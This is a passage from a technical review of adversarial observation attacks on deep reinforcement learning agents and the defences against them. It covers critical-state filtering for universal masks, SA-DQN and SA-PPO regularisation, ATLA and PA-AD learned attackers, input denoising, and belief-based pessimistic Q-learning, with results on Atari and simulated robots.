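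A more general objection to gradient attacks also applies to universal masks. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) argue that local gradients show how to change the next action but miss the effect on rewards much later. The critical-state filter corrects for this only roughly, by choosing the states at which to take gradients. Their attack, STAR, learns which parts of the input to perturb and how to steer the victim into vulnerable states. In their opening example, a wheeled robot still reached its goal when the perturbation was spread evenly over its inputs, but hit hazards and failed when the same budget was concentrated on the inputs for the area in front. A filter that only selects moments would not find this difference, because it does not choose which inputs to perturb.

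### Limits of the filter

The filter computes the variance of Q-values across actions, so it needs a Q-value for every action. PPO training does not produce Q-values, as Zhang and colleagues noted in 2020. The critic estimates only V(s), a single value for each state, so the filter cannot compute a variance from it.

The policy's action probabilities can replace Q-values in the filter, but they measure how strongly the policy favours an action, which is not always how much the action matters. A policy may have settled on one of several equally good moves, and the filter would then keep a state where the choice is harmless. Critical states can also be learned from recorded play. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) looks for the states that most influence a prediction of the return. In its Pong test, disturbing the agent's actions in the 30 states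 ranked most critical changed the win rate more than disturbing them in the states ranked highest by earlier methods. The test disturbed the actions directly, however, and did not involve training an observation mask on those states.

Tekgul and Marchal's algorithm for robots also takes a filtered data set as its input, but filtering is even harder in continuous control because the formula needs a finite list of actions. Liang and colleagues deal with the same problem by training a Q-network and using 50 steps of gradient descent to approximate the best and worst actions. An attacker could adapt that method but would have to learn a Q-function for the victim.

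The data come from a single episode of normal play, and filtering cannot add the losing positions that the attack later produces. Filtering also leaves clusters of nearly identical frames, because a ball approaching the paddle is critical for several frames in a row. The filtered set therefore has fewer distinct examples than frames.

### The missing ablation

Tekgul and Marchal report no ablation of the filter, that is, no experiment that removes only the filter to find out what it contributes. Comparing UAP-S with OSFW(U) does not isolate the filter's effect, because the two also use different algorithms.

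To isolate the filter, an experimenter would record an episode, apply the filter, and count the n states that remain. The experimenter would then run the same algorithm, with the same perturbation budget, on three data sets:

- the n states that passed the filter;
- n states drawn at random from the same episode;
- the whole unfiltered episode.

Comparing the filtered set with the equally sized random set would show whether the choice of states matters. Comparing the random set with the whole episode would show the effect of more data. If the mask trained on filtered states beat the one trained on random states but lost to the one trained on the whole episode, the filter would be selecting useful states but discarding others that also help.

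The 95% stopping rule would end the three runs at different points, so each run should get the same number of DeepFool updates. For Atari agents, the budget should be well below ε = 0.01, to leave room for a difference in return. The experimenter should repeat the random draw, shuffle the order of the states, and use several recorded episodes and independently trained victims. Filtered states come in clusters, so another control could draw random runs of consecutive frames with the same lengths as the clusters. The main measure should be the return in new episodes, first without a defence and then with each defence under test. If the filtered mask did better only on undefended agents, it would not be a harder test of defences.

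The closest published experiment, by Xiao and colleagues, predates the filter. They computed two universal perturbations from the first k frames of an episode in the driving simulator TORCS, one from the 20% of frames with the largest Q-value variance and one from the 20% with the smallest. The perturbation from the high-variance frames did more damage. This supports the idea behind the filter, but the experiment had no random set of equal size for comparison. The difference could therefore arise because low-variance frames are unusually poor training data, even if high-variance frames are no better than average. The samples were also small. With k = 60, each perturbation came from 12 frames, and in Pong, with k = 10, from only two.

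Xiao and colleagues also offer a proof that attacking a state with higher Q-value variance lowers the expected return more. The proof assumes that higher variance means a greater loss from the changed action, which need not be true. For example, the Q-values (2, 2, 0) have a higher variance than (1, 0, 0), but switching between the two best actions in the first state doesn't reduce the expected return, while any change from the best action in the second state reduces it by one.

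No later study appears to have run the full comparison, and several newer universal attacks do not use the filter. Kalra and colleagues train on the whole set of demonstrations. Wang and colleagues trained their universal mask for DreamerV3 on a buffer of clean frames, so its weak result on Pong does not show how a filtered mask would perform. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (*Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability*, 2026) attack an agent that labels network traffic as benign or malicious. They start from a sample of the training data, and their ablation tests other parts of the method. Even Tekgul left the filter out of the fingerprinting work with Asokan, and the masks still had high fooling rates.

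## Adversarial training and robust regularisation

The most direct defence is to train the agent under attack. For an image classifier, this means adding perturbed images with their correct labels to the training data. A reinforcement learning agent has no correct labels, and perturbations during training also change the states the agent reaches and the rewards it collects.

### Early adversarial training

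Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, trained an A3C agent to play Pong well and then continued its training with random noise or an FGSM perturbation in every frame. The retrained agent withstood FGSM, even at larger budgets than the one used in retraining. They also mapped the actions the network chose for slightly different versions of one frame. Small changes still switched the action, and the map looked even more fragmented than before retraining. The agent had learned to cope with the perturbations it met in training, but other small perturbations could still harm it.

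Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, took DQN agents that had nearly mastered Pong or Breakout and perturbed each training observation with probability p, using FGSM at ε = 0.004. With p at 0.2 or 0.4, the return fell and then recovered. The recovered agents played almost as well as before on clean frames, and they played better under attack than ordinary agents. With p at 0.8 or 1, the agents did not recover during the experiment, probably because an agent under almost constant attack rarely wins a rally and so sees few examples of good play.

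*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues, 2017) trained agents against a different attack, which pushes the agent towards the action with the lowest Q-value instead of merely away from the best one. The agents became better at handling changes in physical properties such as mass and friction, but the paper did not test whether they had also become harder to attack.

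Adversarial training did poorly in stronger tests. Zhang and colleagues retrained DQN agents using Behzadan and Munir's approach, with perturbations in half the frames, and attacked them with ten-step PGD at ε = 1/255. The Pong agent lost every rally under attack, and its return without an attack was only 10.1. PPO agents did even worse. After training with half the steps under attack, the return on clean observations was 174 for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and −11 for Walker2d, compared with 3,168 and 4,620 after ordinary training.

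A year later, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reported clean returns of 2,755 and 4,058 for the same kind of training on these two robots, so the collapse was not inevitable. But the strongest attack reduced those returns to 291 and 733, below the 636 and 1,086 of ordinary PPO agents. Training against a weak attack therefore failed to protect the agents even when they learned the task.

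### The state-adversarial decision process

In a 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues extended the Markov decision process, the usual model of reinforcement learning, to find out what a robust agent should aim for. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards R, transition probabilities p and a discount factor γ. The state-adversarial version, or SA-MDP, adds a set B(s) for each state s, containing everything the attacker may show the agent in place of s. This set is usually the ε-ball, meaning all inputs within a distance ε of s. The attack is again a function ν, which picks a member of B(s) based only on the true state s. For a universal perturbation, ν(s) = s + δ.

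For a given policy π and attacker ν, the expected return from a state satisfies

$$V(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid \nu(s))\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\right]$$

An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) always has a policy that is at least as good as every other policy from every state. Zhang and colleagues proved that a state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP) may have no such policy, at least among policies that respond only to the current observation.

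Their counterexample has three states in a ring, and in each one the agent can stay or move to the next. It earns 1 for moving out of state 1, for staying in state 2 and for staying in state 3, and nothing otherwise. With γ = 0.99, an agent that always makes the right choice has a discounted return of 100. An attacker that can show the agent any state in place of the true one can reduce this return to 0. It shows state 2 when the agent is in state 1, so the agent stays, and state 1 when the agent is in state 2 or 3, so the agent moves.

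Two other policies do better under attack, but neither is best everywhere:

| Policy | Worst-case return from state 1 | From states 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Make the choice that is right for the state shown | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin in every state | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 |

A policy that beat both of the last two policies would need a return of 100 from state 2. Since the attacker can show the agent anything there, the agent would have to stay regardless of what it saw, and then it would never leave state 1. So no policy is best from every state. The coin-tossing agent also outperforms every deterministic policy from state 1, because the attacker gains nothing by misleading an agent that ignores what it sees.

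This result is less of a problem in practice because a developer usually cares about the return from the states in which episodes start, and can still rank policies by that. The example also lets the attacker swap states that require different actions, whereas a change of 1/255 per pixel in Pong does not normally turn an image of the ball near the paddle into one of the ball far away.

### Penalising changes of action

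Zhang and colleagues also proved that the best attack cannot reduce the return by much if perturbations hardly change the action probabilities:

$$\max_s\left[V_\pi(s)-V_{\pi,\nu^*}(s)\right]\le C\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\right)$$

$$C=2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max|R|$$

Here ν* is the best attacker, and D_TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when two sets of action probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no action in common. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the constant C is 19,802, although no attack could reduce the return by more than 200. The bound is therefore informative only if the distance stays below about 0.01 in every state. For a deterministic DQN agent, the distance is either 0 or 1, so the bound is useless if an attacker can change the action in even one state. The theorem is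 a reason to discourage changes of action, but it does not guarantee a good return.

The defence adds a penalty, or regulariser, to the ordinary training loss. For DQN, with a* the preferred action on the clean input, the penalty is

$$\mathcal R_{DQN}(\theta)=\sum_s\max\left\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\neq a^*}\left[Q_\theta(\hat s,a)-Q_\theta(\hat s,a^*)\right],\,-c\right\}$$

The inner part looks for the perturbation that brings a rival action closest to a*, or furthest ahead of it. Suppose that the worst perturbation leaves a* ahead by only 0.2. With c = 1, training keeps widening the gap until a* leads by at least 1 under every perturbation in the ball, and then the penalty stops changing. The full SA-DQN loss is

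$$L(\theta)=L_{TD}(\theta)+\kappa\,\mathcal R_{DQN}(\theta)$$

where L_TD is the usual DQN loss and κ sets the weight of the penalty.

PPO has no Q-values, so SA-PPO compares action probabilities directly, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$L(\theta)=L_{PPO}(\theta)+\kappa\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\hat s)\right)$$

For a robot whose actions follow a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and fixed covariance Σ, the divergence is ½(μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ(ŝ) − μ(s)), which grows with the square of the change in the mean action.

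Unlike the early methods, this defence lets the agent act on clean observations during training and collect ordinary rewards. It uses perturbations only to calculate the penalty. The agent can therefore keep learning the task, and Zhang and colleagues make early training easier still by raising ε gradually from zero.

The inner maximum is hard to compute exactly. A gradient-based search can find a bad perturbation but may miss the worst one. For PPO, the search needs added random noise because the gradient of the divergence is zero at the clean state. Convex relaxation instead replaces the network's non-linear parts with simpler bounds and calculates a value that no perturbation in the ball can exceed. Reducing this upper bound also reduces the true maximum, but the bound may be too high.

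Zhang and colleagues tested both versions at ε = 1/255. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes, first on clean observations and then under ten-step PGD.

| Training | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 21.0 / −21.0 | 34.0 / 0.0 | 1,308 / 56 |
| Half the frames perturbed | 10.1 / −21.0 | 25.4 / 0.0 | 1,126 / 9 |
| SA-DQN, gradient search | 21.0 / 21.0 | 33.9 / 23.7 | 1,245 / 1,006 |
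| SA-DQN, convex relaxation | 21.0 / 21.0 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 1,235 / 1,232 |

Using 50 PGD steps instead of ten did not reduce the returns of the convex-relaxation agents any further. In Freeway, robust training lowered the score on clean observations by about four points. The drop was much larger on HalfCheetah, where SA-PPO had a clean return of 3,632 in the later tests, about half the 7,117 of ordinary PPO.

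### The best attack on a fixed victim

An agent can follow a fragile plan even if its network is perfectly smooth. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this on a small grid with a goal and several traps, using a table of values instead of a neural network. An attacker who could shift the agent's apparent position by one square repeatedly sent it into a trap, because the agent's shortest route passed close to the traps. FGSM does not account for future steps, so it would not reliably find this kind of weakness.

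Reinforcement learning can find it, because attacking a fixed victim is an ordinary Markov decision process. The attacker chooses the state ŝ shown to the victim and earns −r when the victim earns r. The next true state follows the probabilities

$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a)$$

The victim has become part of the attacker's environment. The victim's return under the best attack satisfies a Bellman equation with a minimum in it:

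$$V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\right]$$

Standard theory then implies that a best attack exists and that the attacker never needs to randomise. For small problems, applying this equation repeatedly finds the best attack. For large ones, Zhang and colleagues use PPO to train a neural network that outputs a perturbation, and clip that perturbation to the budget. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's weights or gradients, but must run the victim many times and know its rewards.

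On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the learned attack reduced the return of an ordinary PPO agent from 5,687 to −872, compared with 268 under the strongest earlier attack. On HalfCheetah, the return was 7,117 without an attack, 489 under the strongest earlier attack and −660 under the learned one. The earlier attacks brought the robots almost to a standstill, whereas the learned attack made them run the wrong way. It also reduced the return of SA-PPO agents further than earlier attacks had, from 3,412 to 2,511 on Ant. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network may not find the best attack, so the victim's true worst case could be even lower.

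### Training against a learned attacker

ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) trains the agent and this attacker in turns. The agent plays several episodes under the current attack and updates its policy. Its policy then stays fixed while the attacker plays and updates the attack. These turns repeat, so the agent cannot specialise in defending against a single attack.

When the attacker is fixed, the agent faces a partially observable problem, in which the current observation no longer identifies the true state. Earlier observations and actions can help the agent infer that state. On the small grid, a policy with eight memory states almost cancelled the attack's effect. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained agents with an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next.

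The table gives clean returns, followed by the lowest average return under any of six types of attack. For each method, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness.

| Training | Walker2d (ε = 0.05) | Ant (ε = 0.15) | HalfCheetah (ε = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| SA-PPO | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
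| ATLA, no memory | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| ATLA with LSTM | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| ATLA with LSTM and SA penalty | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

Returns varied a lot between episodes, so the small difference between the last two methods on Walker2d is not meaningful. The results for Ant and HalfCheetah are clearer. ATLA alone left the Ant agent weak, while adding the penalty gave by far the best result on both robots. This supports the idea that a smooth network and a cautious policy address different weaknesses. Memory alone was not enough, since an ordinary PPO agent with an LSTM still fell to a return of −513 on Ant.

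ATLA's attacker must output a number for every input. That is manageable for Ant, which has 111 inputs, but not for an image with thousands of pixels. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) splits the attacker into two parts. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, chooses how the victim's action probabilities should change. An "actor", which needs no training, then uses the victim's gradients to compute a perturbation that pushes the probabilities that way. An Atari agent has at most 18 actions, so the director chooses far fewer numbers than there are pixels.

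This method, PA-AD, relies on the fact that an observation attack can affect the return only by changing the victim's action probabilities. Sun and colleagues proved that at least one optimal attack always pushes these probabilities as far as the budget allows in the chosen direction, so the director needs to learn only the direction. The proof assumes that the actor finds the furthest reachable point, but a few gradient steps may not reach it. Unlike the attacker in ATLA, PA-AD needs the victim's weights, but a developer training their own agent has those. Sun and colleagues report that PA-AD beat earlier attacks on both Atari games and simulated robots, and that training against it made agents more robust.

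### RADIAL-RL, WocaR-RL and CAR-DQN

Other researchers changed the loss instead of adding an attacker to the environment. RADIAL-RL (Oikarinen et al., 2021) calculates upper and lower bounds on each Q-value over the ε-ball. It penalises overlap between the bounds of a better action and those of a worse one, weighting the overlap more heavily when the actions differ more in value. SA-DQN, by contrast, applies the same margin c even in states where the choice of action hardly matters.

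WocaR-RL, by Liang and colleagues, adds an estimate of long-term harm by training a second Q-function to predict the agent's return if the attack continues. This function is trained using the worst next action that a perturbation within the budget could cause, rather than the best next action, as in ordinary Q-learning. The agent then learns from a mixture of ordinary and worst-case values, with the importance-weighted penalty on changes of action. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* that this avoids the extra episodes ATLA requires to train its attacker.

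CAR-DQN, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the main DQN loss. Ordinary DQN reduces the average error in its Q-values, so it can tolerate a large error on a rare input. CAR-DQN concentrates on the largest errors, including errors at perturbed states:

$$\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\left|r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(\hat s,a)\right|$$

Using only the largest error would make training erratic, so the method weights the errors in each batch so that larger ones count more. Its theory assumes that the best action is the same throughout the ε-ball around a state. Under that assumption, an agent can be robust without losing any clean return. This doesn't contradict the three-state example, because there the attacker could swap states that needed different actions. How often the assumption holds depends on the task and the budget. It is more plausible for tiny changes to a game screen than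 for errors in a robot's position near a ledge.

### Reusing experience and keeping the task solvable

ATLA trains the agent and the attacker in turn, so it needs about twice as many steps in the environment as training the agent alone. It also can't easily reuse old experience, because the attacker learns from episodes played by the current agent, and these go out of date whenever the agent changes. Off-policy algorithms need far fewer new steps because they learn from a large store of past ones.

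Nakanishi and colleagues avoid training a separate attacker. The agent and attacker want opposite things, so the attacker's value function is the agent's with the sign reversed:

$$Q_{\text{attacker}}(s,\hat s)=-\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)}\left[Q(s,a)\right]$$

The agent's own Q-function, learned assuming the attack will continue, indicates how damaging each perturbed observation ŝ would be. The formula evaluates the agent's action at the true state s, although the agent chose that action after seeing ŝ.

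The method also softens the attack by penalising distance from a reference distribution p, such as uniform noise within the ε-ball. If the penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence with weight τ, and one leaves out the algorithm's extra reward for randomness, the best soft attacker chooses ŝ with probability

$$\nu(\hat s\mid s)\propto p(\hat s\mid s)\exp\left(-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)}[Q(s,a)]\right)$$

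The attack is close to random noise when τ is large and close to the worst case when τ is small. Nakanishi and colleagues prove that the agent's and attacker's values match in this way for a fixed policy. In practice, the policy keeps changing and the Q-function is an estimate, so an agent trained this way still needs testing against a separately trained attacker.

A second line of work returns to the problem Behzadan and Munir encountered, where too much perturbation stopped the agent from learning. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an agent crossing a narrow bridge. If the attacker hides everything while the agent is on the bridge, no amount of training will get it across. A strong attack near the bridge teaches the agent to take another route if one exists, but if the bridge is the only way, the attack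 makes the task impossible and the agent learns nothing useful.

Their solution is to limit the harm instead of fixing the size of the perturbation. An attack ξ preserves a share α of the reward if, for every state and action,

$$Q^{*}_{\xi}(s,a)\ge Q^{*}_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\left[Q^{*}_{\text{clean}}(s,a)-Q^{*}_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\right]$$

Each Q* is the return of the best policy for that situation. If the agent could earn 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one, then with α = 0.3 the attack must leave a return of at least 44 achievable. The agent may still earn less until it learns how to respond. During training, a learned critic estimates the return for different perturbation sizes, and the attacker uses these estimates to choose a size for each state. Schott and colleagues report that intermediate values of α produced agents that coped with a wide range of perturbation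 sizes and kept their clean performance. These agents did better than those trained with fixed or random sizes. The method changes only the training. A real attacker has no reason to keep the task solvable, so the test should still use the full budget.

### Training on universal perturbations

All these defences prepare the agent for per-state perturbations. In principle this covers universal ones as well, since an attacker who may choose a new perturbation for every state may also choose the same one each time. With J for the victim's expected return,

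$$\min_{\|\nu(s)-s\|\le\varepsilon}J(\pi,\nu)\;\le\;\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}J(\pi,\,s\mapsto s+\delta)$$

A proved lower bound on the left-hand side therefore holds for every universal mask within the same budget. A good score under PGD does not prove such a bound, because PGD does not plan ahead either and a universal mask could still do more damage. Zhang and colleagues also trained their Atari agents for a smaller budget, ε = 1/255 (about 0.004), than the masks of up to 0.01 that Tekgul and Marchal used. These agents received single frames instead of a stack, so the results do not show how the defence works when a mask appears in several stacked frames.

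The opposite approach would be to train the agent on a universal mask directly. This is an easy problem for the agent, because a constant mask hides almost no information. If the network's first layer computes Ws + b, then on masked inputs it computes

$$W(s+\delta)+b=Ws+(b+W\delta)$$

Subtracting Wδ from the bias b cancels the mask completely. A convolutional layer can't do this exactly, because it uses the same bias at every position in the image, but later layers can learn to ignore a familiar pattern. Mixing clean and masked frames in training would stop the agent from depending on the mask. Training this way doesn't teach the agent to resist a different mask, which an attacker with access to the retrained network can compute.

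Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that retraining an image classifier on universal perturbations helped a little but left it easy to fool. They computed ten perturbations for the network, added one of them at random to half the training images, and trained the network for five more passes through the data. A new perturbation computed for the retrained network changed 76.2% of its labels, compared with 93.7% before. When they repeated the procedure with ten new perturbations, the figure rose to 80.0%. Further rounds did not bring it below 76.2%.

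No published study appears to have done the same with a reinforcement learning agent. In the closest result, Kos and Song computed an FGSM perturbation for every tenth Pong frame and reused it on the frames in between. This was as effective as computing a new one for every frame, so a perturbation can remain harmful for at least a few frames. But they tested it on an ordinary agent and did not retrain it on reused perturbations.

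A natural experiment would be to run ATLA with an attacker limited to a single mask δ, which it updates as the agent learns. This attacker would need no network, only one number per input. The agent would train against a long series of masks, each aimed at its current weaknesses, which is closer to the real threat than a fixed set. To test the result, the experimenter would freeze the agent, record new episodes and compute new masks from several random starting points. New masks are needed because a high return under the training masks would show only that the agent had learned to ignore those patterns.

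## Cleaning the observation before the policy uses it

Unlike adversarial training, input sanitisation leaves the policy network unchanged. It puts a function T in front of the network, so that the agent acts on T(o + δ) instead of o + δ. A developer can often add T to an agent that is already trained. But T has to remove the perturbation without removing details the agent needs, such as a ball a few pixels wide, and it has to finish before the agent's next decision.

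### Rounding, smoothing and autoencoding

The simplest cleaners apply one fixed formula to each input. Rounding every pixel to 4 bits leaves 16 grey levels, about 0.067 apart. Suppose a mask adds 0.01 to every pixel. A pixel at 0.470 moves to 0.480, and both values round to 0.467, so the change disappears. But when a pixel at 0.495 moves to 0.505, rounding enlarges the change, because the first value rounds to 0.467 and the second to 0.533.

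If pixel values were spread evenly between black and white, about 15% of pixels would jump like this, each by nearly seven times the original change. Fewer pixels would differ, but the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation on a four-frame Pong input would rise from 1.68 to about 4.3. But game screens have large areas of uniform grey, so the actual result depends on whether those few greys are close to a rounding boundary.

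Smoothing replaces each pixel with an average. A blur averages neighbouring pixels in one frame, which weakens fine patterns. A blur T is linear, so T(o + δ) = T(o) + T(δ), and a mask δ that is the same in every frame remains constant after blurring, though it is usually fainter. Averaging the last three frames shrinks independent random noise by a factor of about 1.7, but it leaves a constant mask unchanged and smears a moving ball.

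An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them. A developer trains it to turn inputs with added noise back into the clean originals, hoping it will also remove patterns that never occur in normal play. It takes one observation and returns one, without assuming anything about earlier observations. It may erase small objects. Pong's ball, for example, covers so few of a frame's 7,056 pixels that a reconstruction without it has a low average error.

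Luu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning*, tried this approach on simulated robots, which receive a short list of numbers instead of an image. They compared rounding, autoencoder-style denoising and vector quantisation, which replaces the input with the nearest entry in a limited list of typical values. They also extended the bound by Zhang and colleagues on the damage an attack can do. If the agent uses the transformation T₁ in training and T₂ at test time, the loss in expected return from any state is at most

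$$\zeta\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\left\|T_1(s)-T_2(\hat s)\right\|_2$$

where ζ is larger for policies that react more sharply to their input. A developer can try to make this small in two ways. One is to use the same coarse transformation in training and at test time, so that a state and its perturbed version usually end up at the same value. The other is to train on unaltered states and add a denoiser at test time.

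Luu and colleagues report that vector quantisation worked best. Their bound doesn't explain why, because it takes the worst case over all states, and some state is always so close to a quantisation boundary that a tiny perturbation moves its quantised value a full step. Quantisation helps when an attack rarely pushes inputs across boundaries, but an attacker who knows the boundaries can try to push inputs across them more often.

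### Predicting the current frame

A cleaner that works on one frame can only use what normal frames look like. Visual Foresight, a defence for Atari agents from 2017, also uses what has just happened. The developer first trains a separate network G on clean play. It takes the last m frames and the actions the agent took, and predicts the current frame:

$$\hat o_t=G\left(o_{t-m},\dots,o_{t-1};\;a_{t-m},\dots,a_{t-1}\right)$$

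The defence then runs the policy on both the frame that arrived and the predicted frame, and compares the resulting action probabilities:

$$d_t=\sum_a\left|\pi(a\mid o_t)-\pi(a\mid\hat o_t)\right|$$

The agent acts on the prediction if d_t exceeds a threshold, and on the frame it received otherwise. *DMBP* (Yang and Xu, 2024) describes the method as both detecting an attack and predicting the original state. Because d_t compares actions instead of pixels, a slightly blurred background in the prediction isn't flagged as an attack.

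The prediction can only contain what the earlier frames and actions determine, so a car that has just entered the screen may be missing. The method also cannot predict the first few frames of an episode. Above all, it assumes the remembered frames are accurate enough to predict from.

### Denoising with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the developer adds noise to clean data in many small steps, and the model learns to predict the added noise. Image generators run this process backwards from pure noise, but a cleaner can start from the perturbed observation to try to recover the nearby clean one.

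Yang and Xu built DMBP (diffusion model-based predictor) for agents that receive lists of state variables, such as a robot's joint positions. It draws an estimate ŝ of the true state from a distribution that depends on the perturbed state s̃, the agent's last action and the model's own recent estimates:

$$\hat s_t\sim p_\theta\left(\,\cdot\mid\tilde s_t,\;a_{t-1},\;\hat s_{t-N},\dots,\hat s_{t-1}\right)$$

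DMBP draws 50 such estimates in parallel and gives the policy their average. The developer trains it on recorded clean play and can combine it with an existing policy. DMBP can also fill in the values of sensors that have stopped working.

DMBP stores cleaned states instead of raw observations, so a perturbation it has removed does not return through its memory, but any error it leaves in affects later estimates and can grow from step to step. Standard diffusion training wouldn't prepare the model for these errors, because it would supply the true past states. Yang and Xu therefore train the model to denoise several consecutive states, each based on the model's own previous output. Their training objective still starts from a true first state, so it doesn't train the model to handle an attack that is already present at the first step.

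### Acting on the worst plausible state

These methods give the policy a single input, and if it is wrong, nothing in the policy allows for that. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, keep a set of possible true states instead, called the belief. The agent takes the action whose worst-case value over that set is highest:

$$\pi=\arg\max_a\;\min_{\bar s\in M_t}Q(\bar s,a)$$

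The belief M starts as every state within the budget ε of the first observation. After each action, the agent works out which states it could have reached, and keeps only those within ε of the new observation:

$$M_{t+1}=\left\{s'\text{ reachable from }M_t\text{ by }a_t\right\}\cap B_\varepsilon(\tilde s_{t+1})$$

Suppose an agent moves along a row of numbered cells, and the attacker can shift its apparent position by one cell. The agent observes cell 5, so it must be in 4, 5 or 6. After it steps right, it must be in 5, 6 or 7. If it then observes cell 5 again, it can't be in 7, which is two cells away, so it must be in 5 or 6.

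Suppose that stepping right again is worth 10 from cell 5 but −10 from cell 6, where it leads into a pit, while stepping left is worth 3 from cell 5 and 2 from cell 6. An ordinary agent would believe the observation and step right. The belief-based agent compares the worst cases, −10 for stepping right and 2 for stepping left, and steps left. It assumes that every past observation was within the budget, but not that any of them was clean. It must also know the budget and how the environment responds to actions.

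Exact tracking is impossible in large environments. For low-dimensional states, Sun and Zheng's BP-DQN uses a recurrent network to turn past observations and actions into a set of guesses about the true state. For Atari screens, their DP-DQN uses a diffusion model trained on clean frames. DP-DQN adds a little noise to the observation, removes noise over several steps, and repeats this to produce a set of cleaned images. The agent then plans for the worst case among them. As published, DP-DQN cleans each observation without using earlier frames.

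DP-DQN does not require the attacker's budget to be known at test time. Sun and Zheng trained it at ε = 1/255 and attacked it with PGD at 15/255 (about 0.059), and it still achieved returns of 19.7 in Pong and 28.9 in Freeway. SA-DQN, trained for the same small budget, dropped to −20.8 in Pong and 0 in Freeway. Without an attack, DP-DQN did worse in Freeway than an ordinary DQN agent, with a return of 28.8 compared with 34. Diffusion is also slow, so Sun and Zheng offer a faster version that needs fewer denoising steps.

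They also tested the cleaner and the worst-case rule separately. In Pong, under the strong attack PA-AD at 15/255, the diffusion cleaner with an ordinary DQN policy had a return of 18.8, close to the full method's 19.3. The worst-case rule without the cleaner, applied to random images from the ε-ball, lost every rally. In a continuous grid world, both parts were necessary: the return was 45.7 with the belief alone, −71 with the worst-case rule alone and 176 with both. A likely reason is that noise on a Pong screen rarely resembles another possible game position, so the cleaned images probably show much the same situation. In a grid world, a shifted position is also a valid one, so the agent may remain unsure where it is.

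### The test-time rule and the learned values

Belief-enriched Q-learning uses the worst case both in the Bellman target during training and when choosing an action. Searching for the worst case at test time slows down every decision. Venkatesh and colleagues, including Sun and Zheng, tested whether training alone makes the Q-values robust, which would make that search unnecessary.

They introduced PB-GT (pessimistic behaviour, greedy target), which uses the worst-case rule to collect training data under attack but learns ordinary Q-values from that data. They then tested each set of learned values with both the worst-case rule and the ordinary greedy rule.

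The main experiment used a 5×5 grid with a goal worth 10, a bomb worth −10, a penalty of 1 per step and a limit of 1,000 steps. The attacker could shift the agent's apparent position by one cell. Venkatesh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 500 random seeds and trained 21 attackers. The table gives the average returns. "Own attackers" are three attackers trained against the same kind of agent. The last column uses each seed's lowest return across all 21 attackers and the no-attack case.

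| Learned values | Rule at test time | No attack | Own attackers | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | greedy | 7 | −612 | −969 |
| Pessimistic | greedy | −15 | −690 | −976 |
| Pessimistic | worst-case | −687 | −435 | −744 |
| PB-GT | greedy | 7 | −564 | −950 |
| PB-GT | worst-case | −732 | −611 | −848 |

Pessimistic training gave no protection with the greedy rule. Switching to the worst-case rule improved the worst-case return for 89.6% of seeds with the pessimistic values and for 76.4% with the PB-GT values. Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from the rule. The averages favour the rule a little less strongly. Starting from PB-GT with the greedy rule, switching to the worst-case rule adds 102 points, and then switching to pessimistic values adds another 104. The learned values matter on this grid, but only in combination with the worst-case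 rule.

Their other experiments support the conclusion more clearly. On a continuous version of the grid, the worst-case rule did well under attack with both sets of values while the greedy rule did badly, and pessimistic training gave no measurable benefit. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 steps, they changed only the rule, keeping an ordinary agent's network. Under an attack that searched random perturbations, its return rose from 300 to the maximum of 500.

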